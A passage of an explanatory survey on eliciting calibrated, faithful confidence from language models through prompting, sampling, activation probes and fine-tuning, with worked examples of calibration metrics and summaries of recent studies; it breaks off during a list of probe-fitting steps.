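# Prompting, probing and fine-tuning as ways to elicit honest uncertainty from language models

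## What honest uncertainty means and how it is scored

Large language models state wrong answers about as fluently as right ones. Researchers therefore try to get a confidence from the model along with each answer, which is a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. A user can ask the model for this number, someone with access to the model's internal workings can calculate one from them, and a developer can train the model to state a better one.

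In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that reasons in text before it answers, which British city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. The model wrote that it was not fully sure, answered York, and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, scored the same answer 0.665. Xi and colleagues then prepared training text that replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, so the confidence given for York became 66, and fine-tuned a related model on thousands of such examples.

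The third kind of reading comes from the fine-tuned copy, and Xi and colleagues report it as averages over groups of questions. One group is the 100 questions from the trivia test TriviaQA on which the original model stated the least confidence. On these questions, the original model's stated confidence averaged 0.68, the probe's scores averaged 0.19, and the fine-tuned copy's stated confidence averaged 0.30. About 14% of the answers were right.

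Both York numbers look too high for a wrong answer, but we can't tell from one answer, because about a third of answers given with 66% confidence should be wrong. To judge a source of confidence, we first have to decide what the number should match, and then score it over many answers.

### Where the readings come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes what happens next. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each one using the surrounding text. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could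 come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Those token probabilities apply to particular wordings, so they don't directly measure the model's confidence in a claim. For example, "York" and "It was York" make the same claim but have different probabilities. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) stressed this limitation in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, their survey of the methods then in use. One way around it is to show the model a statement, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the token "Yes" as its confidence.

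Mahaut and colleagues also distinguished two easily confused quantities. P(True) is the probability that a given statement is true, while P(I know) is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, which can be estimated before it answers. Hidden states can also be taken before or after the model works out a solution, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both.

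A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a confidence with one short formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds the products and the constant b, and passes the total through the logistic function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 0.69 gives about 0.67. Xi and colleagues take h from layer 24, at the last token before the answer begins. They fitted w and b by logistic regression on about 10,000 of the model's answers, each labeled right or wrong, without changing the language model.

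Sampling agreement measures confidence without access to the model's internals. A researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often the same answer comes back. In Keeling and Street's illustration, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials has a confidence of around 95%. If it names him 40 times and divides the rest between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, its confidence in Fincher is around 40%. The count depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random each answer is. At a temperature of zero, the model would normally give the same answer every time, so agreement would not measure its confidence.

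Agreement is different from empirical accuracy, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct and requires an answer key. Suppose the correct answer is Glasgow, but a model answers York 18 times in 20 and Glasgow twice. Agreement on York is 0.9 and empirical accuracy is 0.1. If the model also states high confidence in York, that answer is a confident misconception, which means a wrong answer that a model gives consistently and with high confidence.

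Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large matrix in the model. For a large matrix with 5,120 rows and columns and thin matrices whose shorter side is eight, LoRA trains about 82,000 numbers instead of 26 million. Xi and colleagues retrained every weight in their copy of the model, while ConfTuner, a method they compared theirs with, uses LoRA.

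### Accurate confidence and faithful confidence

A model's expressed confidence can be called honest in two senses. It is accurate, or calibrated in the usual sense, if it matches how often the model is correct, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. It is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

Stated confidence can be faithful without being accurate, or accurate without being faithful. If a model absorbed the York error from its training text, answers York on every trial, and states 95%, its statement is faithful but badly inaccurate. Suppose another model gets about 70% of trivia questions right and writes 70% after every answer, whether it would repeat that answer every time or change it from one trial to the next. Its confidence is accurate across the whole set but reflects nothing about the state of the model on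 any particular question. Keeling and Street cite a similar warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who noted in 2022 that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave faithfulness a formula. They divide a response into its separate assertions, A₁ to A_N, and compare two numbers for each:

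faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Here dec(A) is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion from the wording of the response alone. The other number, conf(A), is the model's internal confidence, which they estimate by asking the question again K times:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / K

A response might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and that he was born in 1961. If the model is sampled 20 more times, and none of the new answers contradicts the first claim but eight contradict the second, its internal confidence is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, so the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the response scores 0.8. If the model had written "I think he was born in 1961", and readers took that to mean 60%, the response would have scored 1. Hedging the claim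 that he is a politician as well would have lowered the score again, because the formula penalizes needless hedging as much as missing hedging. The calculation does not use Obama's real year of birth.

A model that never hedges can still get a good average on easy questions, because its internal confidence on them is high. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the responses into ten bands of internal confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on this measure, which they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

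Both numbers in the formula are estimates. Researchers estimate decisiveness by using another language model as a judge. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared their judge's scores on short answers with human ratings of the same hedging phrases and found a correlation of 0.67, which is respectable but far from perfect. Researchers also have to decide whose reading should count, because a model might consistently use "perhaps" for a level of confidence that no human reader would guess. Liu and Cohan (2026), who make this point in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, infer the meaning of each phrase from the model's own usage by averaging the internal confidence of the sentences in which it appears.

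Internal confidence is the harder of the two to measure, because no known component of a language model stores it as a readable number. The usual substitute, agreement across 20 samples, is coarse. If the true rate of agreement is 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11, so even a perfectly faithful model would lose points because of sampling noise. Liu and colleagues settled on sampling after preliminary tests in which other estimators of internal confidence matched the models' wording poorly. Whether a model is found to be unfaithful therefore depends on the estimator.

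Keeling and Street consider it plausible, though unproven, that language models have credences, the philosophical term for degrees of belief. Even if models do have them, they argue, the techniques in use may fail to track them. This matters little for many practical purposes, because anyone with an answer key can check whether confidence is accurate, and accurate confidence is all a user needs when deciding whether to double-check an answer. No answer key exists for faithfulness, so researchers can only compare one estimate with another.

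Probes are hard to classify under either of the two standards. A probe takes its input from inside the model, but it is trained on labels for whether answers were right. Its output is therefore a prediction of correctness from internal information, and treating that number as the model's own belief requires a further argument.

### Three scores, worked on ten answers

Most studies score confidence against correctness with three measures, and a small example shows how they differ. Two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A states a confidence of 0.70 every time. Model B states 0.95 on its seven right answers and 0.75 on its three wrong ones.

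Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |cₖ − aₖ|

In this formula, n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, cₖ the average confidence in that bin and aₖ the share of its answers that are right. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall into two bins. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the upper bin (0.95 against 1) and 0.75 in the lower bin (0.75 against 0). Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.26, which is poor.

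AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. Model A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Model B puts all 21 in the right order and scores 1. If it had put 0.99 on one of its wrong answers, that answer would have outranked all seven right ones, and its AUROC would have dropped to 14/21, or 0.67. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

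The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Model A is off by 0.3 on seven answers and by 0.7 on three, for a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Model B is off by 0.05 on seven and by 0.75 on three, for a score of 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.5625 = 0.1705, which is better because lower scores are better. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true probability, which is why some developers build the score into training rewards.

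Model A scores better on ECE, and Model B scores better on the other two measures. Model B is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. Checking everything below 0.8 catches all three of its errors and includes no correct answers, whereas with Model A the user must check all ten answers or none.

### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition from weather forecasting, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, explains the disagreement. It splits the Brier score into three terms:

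Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Write a for the overall share of right answers. The terms are then:

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Despite its name, reliability is an error term, so lower is better. It is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more across bins, meaning that different confidence levels separate better answers from worse ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

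| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.1705 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1705 |

Model A has no reliability error and no resolution. It is like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days. The forecasts are well calibrated, but they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Model B has the highest resolution possible on these ten answers, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, but loses most of that advantage because its stated confidence is too high when it is wrong.

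Poor reliability is also the easier fault to repair. Anyone who knew Model B's pattern of errors could read 0.95 as 1 and 0.75 as 0, and the Brier score would fall to zero. Model A can't be corrected this way because it gives the same number for every question. The correction also assumes that Model B's pattern stays the same on new questions, which is often false in practice.

Real models come close to Model A's position. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that verbalized confidence had about half the ECE of sampling agreement on the same 842 questions, but also about half the resolution. Sampling agreement had the better Brier score. Judging by ECE alone would have ranked verbalized confidence higher.

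Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores are safe to compare only between sources of confidence on the same answers. A model that is right 6% of the time can get a low Brier score by putting low confidence on everything. Xi and colleagues' probe scored slightly better on SimpleQA (0.076) than on TriviaQA (0.081), even though SimpleQA is a much harder set of factual questions and the probe's resolution fell from 0.116 on TriviaQA to 0.004 on SimpleQA. A constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would have scored about 0.061 on SimpleQA, better than the probe, although setting that constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance.

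ECE also depends on the choice of bins and the sample size, which matters when two published figures are close. With two equal bins instead of ten, all of Model B's answers would fall into the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.70, and its ECE would improve from 0.26 to 0.19 with no change in the model. Ghosh and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with ten. Small samples tend to raise ECE, because accuracy is noisy in bins with few answers and taking absolute values keeps the errors from canceling out. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers and between 0.028 and 0.053 on random samples of 500.

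All three measures also depend on which answers received a confidence score. On NQ-open, a set of real search queries, Qwen3-14B gave a readable confidence for only 72% of its answers. Xi and colleagues call this share coverage and report it with the other measures, because a source of confidence can look better than it is if the missing scores belong to the hardest questions.

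## The case for asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. A developer adds a sentence to the prompt and reads the number in the reply. This requires no labeled answers, no access to the model's weights and no further training, so it works on closed models, which companies offer only through a text interface. Users can also read the result without any other tool.

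Some recent closed models estimate their confidence well when asked. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, and asked for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 each time. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. However, five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. All three companies have since released newer models.

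The near-tie with the volunteer somewhat overstates how well the models judge their own uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual stated confidence improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 with the same constant strategy, but the volunteer's actual stated confidence improved on that by 0.103.

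### Four ways to ask

Applied to the question from the York example, a percentage prompt might read:

> Which British city was the first to be European City of Culture? Give your best guess, then the probability from 0% to 100% that it is right.

The model writes an answer and a number, and a short program extracts the number and divides it by 100. The user can also ask for the number in a second message, after the model has answered. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried both versions on GPT-3.5 in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The ECE on TriviaQA was nearly twice as high with two messages (0.131) as with one (0.068).

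A verbal scale replaces the number with a phrase:

> Give your best guess, and describe your confidence as almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely or almost no chance.

Someone then has to turn the phrase into a number. Tian and colleagues did this both by surveying 123 people on the probability they took each phrase to mean and by measuring how often the model was right when it used each phrase. The measured values worked much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (an ECE of 0.125, against 0.306 for the survey values), but they require labeled answers, which removes one of the advantages of prompting.

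A developer can also ask for several candidates:

> Give your four best guesses, each with the probability that it is right.

The most probable guess becomes the answer, and its probability becomes the confidence. The idea of asking for several guesses comes from psychology, where people grow less overconfident after they consider alternatives. A model that also has to assign probabilities to Glasgow and Edinburgh has less left for York, as long as it keeps the total near 100%.

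P(True) takes two steps. The model answers the question, and a new prompt then shows it both the question and the answer:

> The question was which British city was the first European City of Culture. The proposed answer is York. Is the proposed answer true or false?

The researcher ignores what the model writes and takes the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false"))

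If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.20, with the rest on other tokens, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This measure can take any value between 0 and 1, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not return. Without them, a researcher can ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies, which costs more.

### What the first studies found

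Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They worked mainly with base models, which are trained only to predict text. Chat models are trained further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training raises the probability of the ones they prefer. This can concentrate nearly all the probability on one reply, regardless of how often that reply is right.

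Recent models still show the effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and chat versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. The chat versions answered more questions correctly, but their ECE was about 0.16 higher on average.

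Tian and colleagues found that asking could undo some of this damage. They tested five chat models on three sets of factual questions, and these are the ECE figures for GPT-3.5:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across 10 samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
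| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Verbal scale, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

Tian and colleagues could not access the closed models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from ten sampled answers. For those models, the result shows that stated confidence beat agreement among the samples, though later papers often cite it as evidence that stated confidence beats token probabilities. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2, the one open model.

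Much of the benefit of asking for four guesses came from changing the overall level of the model's confidences. Rescaling the confidences with a single parameter, fitted on labeled answers, reduced the one-guess prompt's expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. The same rescaling brought the four-guess prompt's ECE to 0.051, so most of the difference between the two prompts disappeared.

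In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic and law, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The models nearly always stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4, the best model they tested, had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of only 0.63. On a set of school math problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step, got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but because its confidence never varied, it could not help anyone identify the wrong answers.

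They also compared five prompts, and none was best in every case. Asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, the most consistent gains came from showing the model its answer in a fresh session and asking how likely it was to be correct. Repeated sampling did more to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Agreement across five of GPT-3.5's answers had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.56 for a single stated confidence score.

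Weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence can combine the two signals. If a model answers York twice, with 90% and 80% confidence, and Glasgow once, with 60%, the combined confidence in York is 170/230, or 0.74. With GPT-4, this method had a higher AUROC than plain agreement on five of six datasets. But on the math problems its AUROC fell to 0.41, which is worse than chance, and the two methods had the same average AUROC over the six datasets.

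### A few round numbers

Newer models still cluster their stated confidence on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight different values on the whole dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favored a handful of values. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

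This matters to anyone who wants to set aside doubtful answers for checking. With Qwen3-32B's numbers, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the film labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy had to set aside 39.7% of the labels, because no threshold would set aside a share between those two.

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose to use the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned some probability to other digits in each position, and their method takes the average:

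confidence (%) = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.1, so it contributes 86 on average. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, it adds 4 on average. The confidence is then 90%, instead of the 95% given by the most likely digits. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

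On the film reviews, this produced 630 distinct values, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the labels. Across four datasets, the method raised the accuracy of the retained answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging the numbers stated in four separate samples did about as well but took four times as much computation. Gains on other measures were small. AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.234. The method distinguishes between answers that all received 95%, but it does little to correct the overconfidence.

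It also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with the closed models for which prompting is most useful. Asking for two candidate labels doesn't need them, and in the same experiments it had better AUROC (0.689) and ECE (0.202), although its accuracy after rejection was slightly worse. Confidence values also don't always cluster. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence, and its answers were right more often at higher values.

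### Reasoning before answering

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not improve stated confidence. They tested models that came before reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes as they go. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same underlying models. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

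More accurate answers don't explain all of this. On a set of unambiguous search questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited one model's reasoning on TriviaQA and asked it again for its confidence. With the full reasoning, its ECE was 0.042 and its AUROC 0.782. Removing the passage in which it assessed its own confidence changed little (0.063 and 0.763). Removing the passages in which it considered and rejected other answers harmed calibration most (0.161 and 0.734). Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened the ECE to 0.109 but improved the AUROC to 0.837, because the model then almost always gave a confidence of 95% or 65%, and was usually right when it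 gave 95%.

Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Since the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the reasoning itself caused the improvement.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned on 270 questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56, barely above chance, with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of it. On questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens left accuracy almost unchanged (51% to 53%) but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

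Their explanation is that the stated number summarizes the alternatives the model has just written down. As evidence, they gave the reasoning alone to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and derived a confidence from the answers it judged likely. That confidence detected errors about as well as DeepSeek's own number (an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85). They conclude that the model has no hidden confidence it could report. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a model that cannot state its confidence in a short reply might still have the information in its hidden states.

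It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning can only apply to the question, like P(I know) in the previous section, while confidence stated afterwards can apply to the particular answer. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer should therefore ask for the model's confidence after it has answered.

Longer reasoning does not always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding the word "Wait" when they were about to finish, and calibration did not reliably improve. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that bigger reasoning budgets can cause overconfidence, with the model's stated confidence rising as it builds its case. The budgets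 in that study were instructions, such as a request for two or three sentences of reasoning. The argument fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that ordinary chat models were worse calibrated after reasoning than before it on the search questions. Reasoning seems to help when the model considers other answers, and may hurt when it only argues for its first one.

Podolak and Verma note that stated confidence is attractive because it takes little compute, but that in their tests it carried little information when the model answered without reasoning. Their model wrote about 15 tokens per question without reasoning and over 220 with it.

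### Hedging as a signal

People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, but they notice words like "probably". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested whether such hedges predict correctness. They collected human ratings of hedged answers on a scale from 0 to 100, trained a small model to predict the ratings, and used it to score ordinary replies. The small model's predicted ratings were typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task.

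Real readers probably disagree more than this suggests. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for a given level of confidence, and kept only about 13,000 of 50,000.

They compared a plain question, a question with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and a request for a number. These are the AUROC figures for GPT-5-mini:

| Prompt | SimpleQA | NQ-open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
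| Plain question | 0.759 | 0.543 | 0.567 |
| Instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.808 | 0.602 | 0.665 |
| Request for a number | 0.808 | 0.739 | 0.791 |

Hedges in answers to plain questions were only weakly related to correctness on the two easier datasets, NQ-open and PopQA. Instructing the model to hedge helped on every dataset, but the hedges matched the numerical confidence scores only on SimpleQA. Refusals may have contributed to that result, because the AUROC calculation counted them as zero confidence. On NQ-open and PopQA, the hedges had a lower ECE than the numerical scores (0.211 against 0.322 on NQ-open). Hedges can therefore convey a more realistic overall level of confidence but be less useful for deciding which answers to check.

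### Overrating its own answers

Chat models mark each piece of text as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to test whether models favor their own answers. They presented each of the four options in MMLU questions twice, once as the assistant's reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

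Models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own. Averaged over six open models, the difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale. GPT-5.2, a closed model, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. The open models' confidences were also incoherent. Only one of four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but when the answers were presented as the model's own, the totals ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the format.

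The fix is to copy the model's answer into a new user message before asking about it. On MMLU, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for the verbal scale. This method requires no training and works on closed models.

These figures probably overstate the benefit in normal use. Three of the four options are wrong by design, so anything that lowers confidence overall will improve the score. On TruthfulQA, ECE improved by 0.06 to 0.08. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no clear difference in how much confidence changed for right and wrong answers. The repair seems to correct the overall level of confidence more than it improves the use of confidence to identify errors.

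### Comparisons with token probabilities

In the same experiments, P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages for all six open chat models, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. Published comparisons between stated confidence and signals from token probabilities often conflict like this, partly because token probabilities depend on the text before the answer.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the text in front of an answer matters when computing the answer's token probability. They changed only that text and kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed. For an answer of n tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), so that long answers would not score lower merely because of their length. They tested five open models on four datasets, for a total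 of 20 settings.

When the answer followed the bare question, its token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, token probability averaged 0.757 and exceeded stated confidence. The average token score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, moving from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The better signal changed in eight of the 20 settings by a clear statistical margin, both on ECE and on AUROC.

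Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Telling the model to give only a short guess was enough to erase the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence, even though the instruction did not mention confidence. The flips disappeared on AUROC when the models chose from listed options, so the problem mainly affects free-text answers.

Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording, although Xiong and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that it applies to an answer's meaning and not to a particular phrasing. When Kim and Kang supplied models with two accepted forms of the same correct TriviaQA answer, the models gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than an alternative. Replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one lowered confidence by only 6 points. The models were also about 4 points more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's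 wrong answers to the same questions, although the prompt didn't identify the source. Moving an answer into the user's message may therefore not remove all of a model's bias toward its own answers.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a similar weakness when they tested ten methods, including stated confidence and P(True), on 11 models. Most methods gave steady values when only the wording of the prompt or answer changed, but did poorly at giving different values to answers with different meanings. Xia and colleagues compared answers that the models had produced themselves, while the alternative names in the other study were often ones the models would not have used. This may explain why the other study found an 11-point difference while most methods here gave steady values.

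When a model's token probabilities are available, Kim and Kang recommend computing them under the prompt that produced the answer and reporting that prompt in full. A threshold chosen under one prompt may not work under another.

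## The case for reading activations

When a model writes "95%", it compresses everything it has computed about its chance of being right into one or two tokens, which also depend on the wording of the prompt. A probe uses the hidden state instead. The case for probing rests on two claims, that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is correct and that some of this information is missing from what the model writes. If both are true, a classifier that needs little compute can recover the missing information.

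Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect language models to register when a sentence is false. The models learn to predict text, and the text after a false sentence often differs from the text after a true one. For example, a writer is more likely to mention a misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence. A model that registers falsehood will therefore predict better.

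They also explained how a model can write an error that its later activations mark as false. The model commits to each token as it generates it. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible way to begin a sentence, but few endings make it true, and GPT-4 wrongly finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system".

### Early probes, with and without labels

To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed each statement to a language model, recorded a hidden state, and trained a small neural network to predict from that state whether the statement was true. They always trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

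Prompting OPT with a few labeled examples before asking about a new statement gave an accuracy of only about 54%. A network of the same design did no better when it used activations from the older language model BERT, which suggests that the wording of the statements did not give the answers away. However, OPT was not trained to answer questions, so the comparison probably understates how accurate prompting can be with a current chat model.

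Labels are a limitation, because people can't grade every claim a model might make. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records a hidden state for each version. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from the first and the average "No" state from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing the average of this loss:

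loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 every time. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

The formula doesn't use correct answers, yet the method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. They noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format.

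The weakness of this method is that other properties besides truth also reverse between the two versions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) takes up this criticism, noting that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may be something other than knowledge. Burns and colleagues also left calibrating their probabilities to future work. Using labels remains the more direct way to get calibrated confidence.

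### Fitting a probe

Xi and colleagues fitted the probe from the York example in five steps:

1. **Sample answers.** They asked Qwen3-14B about 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA and kept 9,987 of its answers.
2. **Grade them.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the answer key and marked it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. When people reviewed the suspicious cases in a sample of 200, they found one grading error.
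3. **Record a hidden state.** For each answer, they saved the hidden state at one token and one layer.
4. **Fit the weights.** Logistic regression finds the w and b that best predict the grades.
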